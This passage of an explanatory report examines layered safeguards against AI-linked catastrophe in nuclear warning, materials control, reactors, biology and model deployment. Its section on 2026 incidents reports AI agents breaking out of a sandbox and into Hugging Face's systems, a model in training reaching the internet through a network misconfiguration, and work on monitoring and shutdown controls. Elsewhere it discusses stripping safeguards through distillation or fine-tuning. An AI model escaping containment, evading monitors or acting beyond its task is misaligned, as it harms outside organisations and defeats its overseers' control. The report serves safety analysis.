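| Warning arrangement | Chance that an alarm is real |
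|---|---|
| One type of sensor | About 1 in 1,000 |
| One type, with AI that cuts false alarms to a tenth | About 1 in 100 |
| Two independent types that must agree | About 1 in 2 |
| Two types that must agree, but share the cause of a tenth of their false alarms | About 1 in 100 |

The AI makes each alarm ten times as likely to be real, but 99 out of 100 are still false. An officer who has come to trust the better system might forget this. Adding a second, independent type of sensor helps much more. But if a single AI model interprets the data from both sensors, its errors can make both readings wrong at once, and most of the advantage disappears. AI is therefore more useful for improving each source separately than for combining them into one assessment.

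The chance of a real attack also rises in a crisis. If that chance were 1 in 1,000 on a given day, an alarm from a single sensor would have about an even chance of being real, and leaders would have good reason to take it seriously. False alarms are therefore most dangerous during a crisis. Petrov's false alarm came less than four weeks after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, when relations with the United States were very poor.

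Developers also have little data to train these systems on, because there have been few nuclear crises and no large nuclear attack. Peter Rautenbach raised this problem in the Arms Control Association's journal in 2022, and Su and colleagues describe it as a common concern. Developers would have to rely on synthetic (simulated) data, and one of the NTI interviewees stressed that they would need to create and check it carefully. A model could do very well on simulated attacks and still misread something that nobody thought to simulate, such as sunlight on clouds.

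Shaw and colleagues suggest a "multi-model rule", under which several different AI models vote on whether an attack is happening. This could catch an error that only one model makes. But if developers train all the models on the same simulated attacks, the models may share blind spots, and their agreement would give a false sense of security. A radar report that no AI has processed would be a better check.

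AI might also help leaders resolve a crisis. The NTI study suggests that language models could analyze an adversary's likely reactions and propose compromises that people had not thought of. Su and colleagues are more worried, because several studies and war games have found that such models can contribute to escalation or even to nuclear use. The experiment they cite dates from 2024, and later models may behave differently, but nobody can test their advice in a real nuclear crisis. Using a model to suggest more options for diplomats well before a crisis is much less risky than asking it to recommend a response to an attack.

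The extra thinking time could be temporary too. If one country uses AI to act faster, its rivals have a reason to do the same, and all of them may end up with less time than before. AI gives leaders more time only if governments use the minutes it saves to check the warning.

### Which safeguards come first?

SIPRI, NTI and the other analyses cover largely the same safeguards, most of which take effect before a leader has to approve anything. Neither SIPRI nor NTI ranks the safeguards.

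Independent warning sources arguably deserve the highest priority, because they can expose an error whether it comes from a sensor, an AI model or an intruder. Governments already have this safeguard, but could lose it by accident if they let the same software process every source.

Longer decision time helps against almost every kind of false warning because more evidence can arrive. A leader can wait if enough weapons would survive an attack, which is one reason countries put missiles on submarines. Su and colleagues think the risks of launching on warning, particularly on AI-generated evidence, could be a starting point for agreements. But they also find that states seem to be holding more firmly to launch-on-warning policies. Defenders of launch on warning argue that without it, an enemy might hope to destroy the land-based missiles before anyone could fire them. Longer decision time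 may therefore be the most valuable improvement and one of the hardest to get.

Assessing the risks of AI before integrating it into nuclear systems is easier, because a government can do it without a rival's agreement. The United States began a review of its nuclear fail-safe measures in 2022, and Su and colleagues want any such review to consider failures of AI models and threats to the data they use. They also suggest stricter standards for AI in nuclear systems than elsewhere, much as the EU's AI Act imposes heavier duties on riskier uses. Unlike operator training, an assessment can show that an AI tool should be kept out of the warning system altogether.

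Crisis communication lets a leader ask the other side about a warning before responding to it. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Shaw and colleagues want governments to modernise such channels with the same priority and investment as the weapons. Jiang proposes a military hotline between the United States and China for AI incidents. A hotline works only if the other side answers and the leader believes the answer. Convincing fake audio and video make it more important that each side can confirm who is speaking.

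Governments could also ban nuclear weapons that select and carry out their own attacks. Su and colleagues recommend this as an achievable early goal, partly because no such weapon is believed to be in service. A ban would therefore do little to reduce present dangers, but it could prevent new ones. It might have to cover every autonomous vehicle able to carry a nuclear warhead, since a state could otherwise describe its system as conventional.

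*Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, suggests that agreements on AI in nuclear systems may be easier to reach than agreements on other nuclear or AI questions. That is a low standard at present, because New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

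Secrecy makes any such agreement hard to verify. Satellite photographs of missile silos can't show which software analyses a radar signal or whether an officer has learned to approve whatever the software recommends. Su and colleagues describe nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) as opaque and found that even the term means different things in different countries. In China it refers mainly to the software of technical command systems, while the American definition includes the whole infrastructure for warning, planning and directing forces.

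Outsiders don't know how often modern nuclear warning systems raise false alarms, how much AI already contributes to them, or whether sensors that look independent depend on the same AI model. Governments have good reasons to hide some of this information, because an enemy could exploit it. They could still let inspectors who have security clearances but don't belong to the nuclear forces examine it, and disclose whether a review has taken place.

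## What keeps AI from helping someone obtain a nuclear weapon or sabotage a reactor?

The safeguards on a launch order matter only where nuclear weapons already exist. Anyone without such weapons would first need fissile material, which an AI model cannot supply.

Secrecy about weapon design was an imperfect barrier long before chatbots. In the 1960s, Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb using only public sources, and judged the result credible. But OpenAI notes that turning a design into a working weapon takes considerable expertise, which is classified, and someone who had it would still need the fissile material.

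Natural uranium contains less than 1% of the isotope that a weapon needs. Enriching it, which means raising that share, takes an industrial plant. The alternative, plutonium, must be made in a reactor and then separated from the used fuel in another plant. Only governments, and companies working under their control, have done either on the necessary scale. Aum Shinrikyo, the group whose biological attacks failed, had money and trained scientists and looked for uranium on a sheep station in Australia, but it never came close to a nuclear weapon.

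### How fissile material is guarded

Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all their nuclear material. Operators record what they hold and move, the government reports the totals, and inspectors count items, weigh them and take samples. Cameras and seals show whether anyone has moved anything between visits. For the material closest to weapons use, the agency aims to detect a significant loss within about a month.

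Counting works well for solid objects such as fuel assemblies. A plant that handles powders and liquids always has some discrepancy in its books because measurements are imprecise, and an error of 0.5% on five tonnes is 25 kilograms. Cameras, seals and continuous measurements therefore matter more at these plants.

Inspectors can also look in the wrong place. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while they were checking the material it had declared. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information, access to more places and wider rights to take environmental samples. More than 140 countries have brought it into force, but Iran has not.

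The IAEA audits nuclear material but leaves its protection to governments and operators, which provide the vaults, guards, staff vetting and two-person rules. Since 2016 an amended treaty has obliged its members to protect nuclear material inside their borders as well as in international transport. The most reliable protection is to have no material to steal, and many countries have converted research reactors to safer fuel and sent the old fuel away. The Nuclear Threat Initiative counted 22 countries with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material in 2023, down from more than 50 in the early 1990s.

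Export controls restrict access to nuclear equipment. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose 48 member countries coordinate these controls, formed after India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The controls have failed badly at least once, when a network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea for years. Intelligence services partly made up for that failure in 2003 by tracking a shipment to Libya and having it seized. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme that December.

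Intelligence is unusually useful against nuclear weapons programmes because enrichment plants and reactors are large, take years to build and need specialised parts. Iran's enrichment sites at Natanz and Fordow became public in 2002 and 2009, before either was producing much enriched uranium. But early detection doesn't guarantee a response. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found signs that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it admitted, and in 2006 the country tested a weapon.

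These layers are partly independent. Satellites can still observe a country that has expelled inspectors, and an audit of nuclear material may reveal a theft that the guards missed. But inspectors depend on tips from intelligence services, and a government that wants a weapon controls both the guards and the accounts, leaving far fewer layers to protect against the state itself.

### Why biology is harder to control in this way

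| | Fissile material | Pathogens |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Large plants or guarded stores | Existing samples or synthesis |
| Can a small amount be multiplied? | No | Yes |
| Can an auditor tell if some is missing? | Usually, within measurement error | Often not |
| Legitimate users | Few and licensed | Laboratories in nearly every country |

Much of nuclear accounting depends on weighing material accurately, so that a kilogram of plutonium taken from a store shows up as missing. Counting offers much less protection in biology, because someone may copy a sample of a living organism and leave the original intact. Biological starting materials are also cheaper than nuclear ones and in everyday use. Biological safeguards therefore depend on judging customers and their reasons for buying.

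AI advice probably adds more danger in biology than in nuclear weapons. Expert advice on growing a culture could help a novice who can buy most of the supplies, but even the best advice can't supply enriched uranium. Radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, fall in between. Their material is easier to find because hospitals and industry use radioactive sources, but an attack would normally kill far fewer people.

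### OpenAI's lower category

OpenAI has changed how it treats this risk. An early version of its Preparedness Framework tracked nuclear and radiological threats alongside chemical and biological ones. Nine nuclear and radiological specialists questioned a version of its o1 model that OpenAI had not trained to refuse requests.

In April 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats to a "research category". This category has no capability thresholds, whereas in a tracked category OpenAI cannot release a model that passes a threshold without sufficient safeguards. OpenAI commits to studying the risk, and it would consider stronger safeguards, in consultation with the US government, if a model could meaningfully help someone create a radiological threat or significantly speed up work on a nuclear one without detection. It still builds protections against dangerous questions about weapons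 and tests whether its models refuse them.

OpenAI gives two main reasons for leaving nuclear risk out of its tracked risks: there are physical barriers, and nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. A tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, newly possible because of AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI doesn't say which of these criteria nuclear risk fails, but its second reason points to measurability, because staff without clearance can't check a model's answers against classified information. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected to downgrading other risks but was "fine with" this change.

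The argument about physical barriers is convincing for individuals and small groups but much less so for governments. A state that already runs an enrichment plant has passed the hardest barrier, and a lack of know-how may be what still delays it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes a roundtable whose participants expected that AI might automate parts of weapons research, particularly where laboratories have a lot of data. They had established nuclear states in mind and rated this use as less risky than AI advice on decisions. A newer programme would have less data to work with, so it is uncertain how much AI would help, but the difficulty of obtaining material does not rule out that help for a state that can already enrich uranium.

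If secrecy keeps a company from measuring a risk, that doesn't show the risk is small, and it is a reason for someone with clearance to measure it. OpenAI's point about fissile material also does not apply to radiological weapons, although they are in the same category as nuclear weapons. OpenAI says it will put nuclear risks first because they are likely to be much more severe.

Little has changed since. OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 repeats the same reasons, and its two upper risk tiers for weapons describe only biological and chemical threats. In it, OpenAI says it is still working out how nuclear harm could occur. The company does not seem to have published its rewritten Preparedness Framework yet.

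### Anthropic's nuclear classifier

Anthropic dealt with the secrecy problem by working with people who have clearance. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment. It then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs at a level of classification the company could use. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that separates concerning conversations about nuclear subjects from harmless ones, and announced it in August 2025.

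The NNSA could not share secrets and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*. The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly.

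The three figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were concerning, so only about 80 were harmless. Zero false alarms in 80 tests is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 4%. Real users mostly ask harmless questions about power stations, medicine or the news. If, hypothetically, one nuclear conversation in 10,000 is concerning and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will flag about 100 harmless conversations for every concerning one it catches.

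The classifier did raise false alarms in use. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing them. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless. The classifier also caught test questions from Anthropic staff who did not know it was running. This is encouraging, but staff writing deliberately alarming questions are easier to catch than someone hiding their purpose.

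A miss rate of 5.2%, or about 1 in 19, would be respectable for one layer of safeguards. However, Anthropic described the classifier as experimental and applied it to only an unspecified percentage of Claude's traffic. If that share were half, the classifier would catch about 47% of concerning conversations. Like other model safeguards, it does not cover open-weight models. Anthropic offered its approach to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

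Anthropic's formal policy has since concentrated on other weapons. In March 2025 the company added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, according to Anthropic (2026). That came closer than OpenAI's policy to addressing states with their own facilities. But the weapons thresholds in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), for its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, cover chemical and biological weapons, and the card's contents list has no nuclear section, though an earlier card had one. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* that in July 2026 the company was still recruiting analysts for nuclear harm. Anthropic does not seem to have published newer accuracy figures for the classifier.

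There is little public evidence of people trying to misuse Claude for nuclear weapons. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Report Exposes Severe AI Misuse* (2026) describes five cases that could have supported biological weapons and six involving conventional ones, but no nuclear case. Perhaps few people try, because they know they could not get the nuclear material. Monitoring may also have missed some attempts.

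### How a reactor is protected

A sabotaged power reactor could overheat and release radioactive material, but it cannot explode like a nuclear bomb. The Chernobyl accident of 1986, the worst so far, killed about 30 people within months, and a United Nations-backed panel estimated in 2005 that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people might eventually die from it. Sabotage that did as much harm would pass California's threshold for a catastrophe.

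Most reactors have four physical barriers: the ceramic fuel pellets, the sealed metal tubes around them, the steel vessel and pipes that hold the cooling water, and a containment building. At Three Mile Island in 1979 about half the core melted, but the containment kept nearly all the radioactive material inside. Chernobyl's reactor had no full containment.

Shutdown systems protect the barriers. In many reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, so if the power fails, the rods fall in and stop the chain reaction. A second system can inject a liquid that absorbs neutrons. Engineers call the two systems diverse because they work differently, and call duplicate equipment redundant.

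A reactor's protection system does much the same job as a safety instrumented system in a chemical plant. A common arrangement has four separate measuring channels and shuts the reactor down when any two detect a problem. Suppose each channel fails on one demand in 100. Shutdown fails only if at least three channels fail together, which happens about once in 250,000 demands if their failures are independent. But if just 1% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables all four, shutdown fails about once in 10,000 demands. A fault in software that all four channels share could be such a cause. Regulators therefore expect designers to analyse shared software faults, and designers commonly add a backup that uses different technology.

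After a reactor shuts down, its fuel keeps producing heat and needs cooling for a long time. At Fukushima in 2011, the operating reactors shut down correctly after the earthquake. The tsunami then flooded backup generators and electrical equipment at several reactors at once, and three cores melted. Having redundant generators didn't prevent this because they were vulnerable to the same flooding.

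Since 2009, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has required nuclear plants to protect the computers that serve safety, security and emergency functions. Operators typically isolate the most important systems or connect them through devices that let data out but not in. In 2003 a computer worm disabled a safety display at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for nearly five hours, but the reactor was already shut down and an analogue backup was unaffected. In 2019 malware reached an administrative computer at India's Kudankulam plant, but the operator said the control systems were separate and unharmed. Isolation can still fail, as it did when the Stuxnet malware damaged equipment at Iran's isolated Natanz enrichment plant.

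Nuclear regulators have been cautious about AI in safety functions. In 2024 the American, British and Canadian regulators published joint guidance, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which starts from existing nuclear standards and creates no new legal duties. It advises developers to consider how much autonomy the AI has and what would happen if it failed. A tool that searches maintenance documents, such as the one California's Diablo Canyon plant began installing in 2024, needs much less scrutiny than one that could move a control rod. There is no established way to calculate how often a complex AI model will fail in unfamiliar conditions, so it is a poor fit for a protection system that has to meet a reliability target.

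### What would weaken these layers?

OpenAI's reasoning and the roundtable's account both strongly emphasize control of material and technology. For reactors, the most dependable safeguards are physical barriers and diverse means of shutdown and cooling, because they work whether the problem comes from a worn pump, a bad command or an AI agent. All these safeguards depend on people and institutions that can change.

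Insiders are the most obvious weakness, since they already have access. In 1992 an employee of a Russian nuclear institute stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium over several months, and police caught him only by chance. In 2014 somebody, whom investigators suspected was an insider, deliberately damaged a turbine at Belgium's Doel 4 reactor. The reactor shut down safely but was out of service for months. AI advice might make an insider more capable, but two-person rules, vetting and careful accounting would still apply.

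Smaller facilities could erode the advantage intelligence services have now. Modern enrichment plants already use much less space and electricity than those of the 1940s. More sites also mean more chances of a failure. Small reactors have a compensating safety benefit, because each holds less fuel and many designs can cool themselves without pumps. They still need guards and inspectors, and operators may be tempted to spend less on both.

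Reduced inspection would do the most damage because it weakens the monitoring of governments. After Israeli and American attacks on its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran restricted the IAEA's access. By November the agency said it had lost track of a stockpile that had included about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, well above what power reactors use. AI might help inspectors somewhat, and the Federation of American Scientists lists support for verification among the lower-risk uses it would prioritise. Software can search satellite images for new construction, but inspectors still have to enter buildings and weigh the nuclear material inside.

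## Which safeguards do the domains share, and could one failure weaken them all?

Four kinds of layer recur in the safeguards for biology, robotics, critical infrastructure and nuclear systems, even though jobs such as weighing plutonium and checking DNA orders are very different. The first is the safeguards that AI developers put on their models. The second is the people who review orders, watch screens and approve commands. The third is the computers, networks and electricity that most of those people rely on for information. The fourth is the public bodies that test AI models, look for signs of trouble and organise the response.

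The same weakness can appear in several domains without being a common-cause failure. A tired reviewer at a DNA company and a tired operator at a waterworks may both miss something, but neither mistake causes the other. A single failure can weaken all four domains at once only through something they share, such as an AI model, a cloud provider or a government budget.

### How model safeguards work

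Developers can act at several points between choosing the training data and watching how people use the finished model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) covers biological misuse, but most of its measures work in much the same way against other dangers:

1. The developer limits what the model learns, for instance by removing detailed material on weapons from the training data. It can also train a specialised model that diagnoses illnesses but lacks the knowledge needed to make a weapon.
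2. The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, using examples of good refusals and then ratings of its answers.
3. Filters examine the user's request and the model's answer, and can block either one.
4. Account checks establish who the user is. A developer may turn away users in countries under sanctions, or reserve some abilities for verified researchers.
5. Monitoring looks at behaviour over time, which can reveal a purpose that isn't clear from any one conversation.
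6. The developer restricts the release. A few outside users try the model under strict agreements, and others get access as the safeguards prove themselves.

By July 2025, every company in the Forum had included refusal training and automatic filters in its safety policy. Identity checks on users were still experimental or only proposed.

The Forum wants the layers to fail independently, and some combinations come closer to this than others. A refusal depends on the model itself, while a filter is a separate system that can catch what the model lets through. But a developer may build the filter from a similar model, which could make the same mistake on the same request. An identity check shares the fewest weaknesses with the other layers because it doesn't depend on an AI interpreting the request correctly.

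These safeguards also cost money. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it needs. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. A rival can save money by skipping the monitoring, just as a DNA company can by skipping screening.

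Timm, Struppek and colleagues found in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the strength of model safeguards varies greatly by developer and by kind of danger.

### Thresholds for biology and cyber, but none for robots

Developers decide how strong these safeguards must be by testing what a model can do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical.

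| Kind of danger | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a new and highly dangerous threat, or completes the whole process without a person |
| Cyber | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Does this against many well-defended critical systems without a person, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
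| Nuclear and radiological | None | None |
| Robots | None | None |

A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI was still using these definitions in 2026. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High for cyber. On 6 August it concluded that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent, including in training. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September.

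In biology, the High threshold depends on what a person can achieve with the model's help, so safeguards mainly need to control what users get from the model. In cyber, the Critical threshold depends on what the model can do by itself, so safeguards must restrain the model as well as its users, even when nobody outside the company has access.

OpenAI has no threshold for robots. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the company's third tracked category is AI self-improvement, and the less-understood dangers it studies separately, such as AI systems that copy themselves, don't include robots either. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta do not seem to have set a robot threshold in their 2025 policies. Many companies have published no thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates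 AI models, counts 20 companies that had promised to publish a safety policy and 12 that had done so.

One can reasonably argue for leaving robots out of OpenAI's framework, because it is reserved for harm to thousands of people and a robot injures people one at a time. The framework's cyber threshold also covers a model that could break into the software of a whole fleet of robots. But it does not cover a model that has permission to control a robot and fails to notice that its task is dangerous. Astra failed in this way when it tried to put vitamin tablets in a children's snack bowl.

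The same gap exists for AI installed in a control room or a nuclear warning centre. A model's cyber rating doesn't measure how often it would mislead an operator. The Federation of American Scientists wants separate rules for such uses, including independent evaluation before installation, records of what the system did, and a tested way to keep operating without it.

Cyber also needs a different approach to access, because defending a power grid takes much the same skill at finding flaws as attacking it. Refusing everyone access would therefore hurt defenders. The Federation suggests making low-risk defensive tools widely available, managing access to riskier ones, and withholding the most dangerous abilities from everyone except trusted defenders. If an ability is likely to spread anyway, early access gives defenders time to prepare. Someone has to decide who counts as trusted, and a small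 water company may find it harder to qualify than a large bank.

### What disappears when anyone can download the model

Four of the six steps above (filters, account checks, monitoring and restricted release) stop working once people can download the model. Refusals and gaps in the model's knowledge come with the download but may not last, because anyone who has the model can also alter it, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains.

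Users can weaken a model's safety training without meaning to. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which this happened when users adapted a model for their own work, and standard tests often missed the change. Licences are also weak protection. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese researchers allegedly used its models for military purposes.

Open-weight models also have benefits. Researchers can study them closely, and people in countries with few AI companies can build on them. Özcan and colleagues would therefore allow an open release if the developer has credible evidence that it can manage the risks. But no common standard exists, so one company can freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release.

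Keeping models closed gains developers only limited time. In 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. In July 2026 AISI put the gap in cyber skills at four to seven months. If that gap stays the same, an open-weight model could match Astra's September 2026 abilities between January and April 2027. This is a rough projection, since AISI measured the gap on earlier models.

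Abilities can also spread without a release. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that someone could train a second model on the outputs of a first and reproduce the first model's abilities without its safeguards. Better defences can slow this. In OpenAI's internal tests, the average success rate of attempts to extract a model's hidden reasoning, one form of the problem, fell from 54% for GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

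The Frontier Model Forum expects safeguards outside the model to become especially important because unprotected models will probably spread. Such safeguards are already in place, but their strength varies.

| Domain | Layers that still work without model safeguards | What those layers need |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Laboratory skill, synthesis screening, control of samples, surveillance, vaccines | Careful suppliers and steady public funding |
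| Robotics | Limits on force and speed, enclosures, emergency stops | Maintenance, and limits that remote software can't change |
| Infrastructure | Separate safety systems, relief valves, manual operation, spare capacity | Maintenance and trained staff |
| Nuclear | Control of fissile material, launch codes, two-person rules, independent sensors | Inspectors, trustworthy staff and separate sources of information |

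Losing the model safeguards makes harm more likely but not certain. In an invented example, model safeguards fail one time in 20, and the other layers on a pathway together fail one time in 100. If the failures are independent, one attempt in 2,000 gets through. Without the model safeguards, one in 100 gets through, which is twenty times as many, though the other 99 still fail. This increase could happen in biology and infrastructure at the same time if the same open-weight model helped with both.

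The increase would be smaller for nuclear weapons, because a model can't supply fissile material. Many robot owners already choose and configure the model themselves, so a careless owner may be a bigger problem than an attacker.

### People, networks and public bodies

All four domains rely on people, and the Federation warns that a person in the loop can still be a "rubber stamp". That risk depends mainly on how much time the person has. Someone who reviews a DNA order can usually wait and ask the customer for documents. A plant operator may have minutes, and a person standing beside a fast robot may have less than a second. Human approval is therefore a much stronger safeguard in DNA screening than in robotics or nuclear warning.

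AI could make these human failures more likely to happen together. Deceiving a DNA reviewer, a plant engineer and a nuclear officer used to take three separate efforts, each by someone who understood the target's work. A capable model reduces the labour needed for each. The nuclear specialists NTI interviewed already worry about a campaign aimed at many staff at once. But checking a request with a colleague through a separate channel protects staff whether the message came from a model or a human fraudster.

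The domains would be linked more directly if people in several of them took advice from the same model. A blind spot in that model could mislead them all at once, even without an attacker. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but it becomes more plausible as organisations buy tools that run on the same few leading models, sometimes without knowing which model a tool uses.

The Federation describes the physical side of this dependence in detail, mostly with military examples. Governments and armed forces increasingly store data and run AI on commercial cloud services, which need data centres, fibre-optic cables, reliable power, and hardware and software from many suppliers. A failure in one of these can spread to the others. An attack on a power grid, for instance, could cut off the AI tools that intelligence staff use to understand events. In a crisis, civilian and military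 users could also need the same limited computing capacity, and it isn't always clear who would get it.

A long power cut is probably the most realistic single event that could affect safeguards in all four domains. Hospitals, pumping stations, DNA screening software and communications all need electricity, though backup generators can supply many of them for a while. Some of the most important safeguards work without electricity. In many reactors the control rods fall into place when the power fails, and a robot without power stops, although it may drop whatever it was holding.

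Public bodies can be a shared weakness too. In the United States, NIST will verify the software that screens DNA orders, and it also houses CAISI, which tests AI models. A deep cut to NIST's budget could weaken both DNA screening and the testing of models for biological and cyber dangers in the same year, without an attack or a technical fault. It would barely affect the nuclear safeguards, because other agencies run them.

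The Federation bases its recommendations on government capacity. It calls for agencies with enough expertise to check developers' claims themselves and for a national system for reporting AI incidents. Concentrating scarce experts in one office would help agencies notice a problem that appears in several domains. But it would also make that office a single point of failure, so the agencies that regulate laboratories and power stations need some expertise of their own.

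### AI agents on real systems in 2026

The idea that one AI system could defeat several layers of safeguards by itself was mostly theoretical until July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Astra was not involved. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the breach led to a series of admissions of similar incidents, including the hacking of an Australian government website. According to eWeek, Anthropic and Meta disclosed cases in which their models reached real organisations during tests.

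In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". No court has tested that claim yet, and the 80 incidents may vary widely in seriousness.

At least three safeguards failed at OpenAI in July. Training did not keep the agents within their task, the sandbox (an isolated environment) did not contain them, and monitoring did not lead anyone to stop them in time. Hugging Face's own defences then failed too.

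Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a later test in which OpenAI replayed the recorded activity with its new monitoring system switched on. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, which would have left plenty of time to stop them. However, OpenAI built the system after the incident and knew what to look for, so the replay is weaker evidence than detecting something new would be.

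On 20 September, a model in training used a mistake in the network's configuration to reach the internet. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still going.

| Layer | July | 20 September |
|---|---|---|
| The model's training | Failed | Failed |
| Isolation from the internet | Failed | Failed |
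| Automatic monitoring | Did not prevent the breach | Raised an alert within 15 minutes |
| Human response | Too late to prevent the breach | Began within 18 minutes |

OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The September result is encouraging, but it comes from OpenAI's own account, and an 18-minute response is too slow for some dangers. In one laboratory test, an AI model took just over 16 minutes to get from the edge of a factory network to its control zone.

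OpenAI has changed several layers of its safeguards since July. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the Hugging Face incident showed why OpenAI should not rely on sandboxing alone. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and has its strongest models continually try to break out so that staff can find the gaps first. IT之家 describes a central "control room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The shutdown switch is part of the computing system that runs the models, so it works even if a research team has not built its own, and it depends less on the people and software running each experiment.

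OpenAI has also slowed its model development. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* names the Hugging Face incident and Astra's cyber abilities as the two developments that showed the risks were growing. OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A pause works as a safeguard only if the company is willing to lose time to its competitors.

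Outside evaluators are another new safeguard. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations that will work with its internal models and systems. Apollo Research will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers, and will assess whether OpenAI would notice. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest training run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will study models during training. These groups are more independent than OpenAI's staff, but they still need the company's permission to access its models and systems.

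The incidents show that a single AI system can challenge several digital layers one after another. Skill at finding flaws helps an agent both escape a sandbox and break into another company's network, so the two failures are not independent. An attacker who is good at passing every layer poses the same problem. The public accounts describe no physical damage, laboratory experiments or access to nuclear systems, so they offer little evidence about the physical layers in the four domains.

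### Do the domains interact, or do physical layers keep them apart?

The Federation of American Scientists concludes that the danger from AI comes from interactions between increasingly capable tools and the institutions and infrastructure they work through, not from any single domain. It calls this a shift from domain-specific to system-level risk. Governments built separate institutions for nuclear weapons, disease and cyberattacks, and each may miss a problem that starts in another's area.

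Suppose intruders black out part of a country during a military crisis. The blackout disrupts communications and the AI tools that analysts rely on, and nobody can quickly prove who was responsible, so leaders may assume the worst. A cybersecurity failure could therefore make a nuclear decision more dangerous even if the intruders never breach a nuclear system.

The Federation bases its argument on the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, and thinks AI may increase all three factors at once. If each doubled, the risk would rise eightfold. The Federation uses the formula to find places to intervene, not to calculate risk, and has no measurements of how much AI has changed any of the factors. Its conclusions come from six roundtables and other discussions with several hundred people. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, helped fund the work. The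 participants are well placed to see how one domain could affect another, but their discussions can't establish how often that would happen.

The main objection is that physical layers, such as relief valves, don't depend on any AI model. The Federation acknowledges much of this, writing that experimental constraints in biology "remain significant" and that AI may not currently enable anyone to build a nuclear weapon. For radiological and nuclear threats, it is more concerned that AI could help people plan the use of existing material or weapons.

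The objection is convincing for harms that require overcoming a physical barrier, such as a terrorist group building a nuclear bomb. It is much less convincing for a mistaken nuclear launch, where the weapons are ready and the remaining safeguards are mainly information and human judgement. A pandemic falls in between, because the need for laboratory work limits who can start one but not how far it spreads.

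Physical layers can also lose their independence over time. They need inspection and maintenance, which depend on budgets. A company might connect a safety system to an AI tool to save money, or a laboratory might let robots do work that once required a skilled person. The Federation advises against putting AI into tightly coupled systems, in which one step triggers the next before anyone can intervene, unless there is a strong reason. If a few layers share a cause for even a tenth of their failures, adding more of the same kind provides very little extra protection. Operators can look for shared causes by asking suppliers which AI models, cloud services and networks each safeguard needs, and what it does when one is unavailable.

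## What would a pathway to human extinction need?

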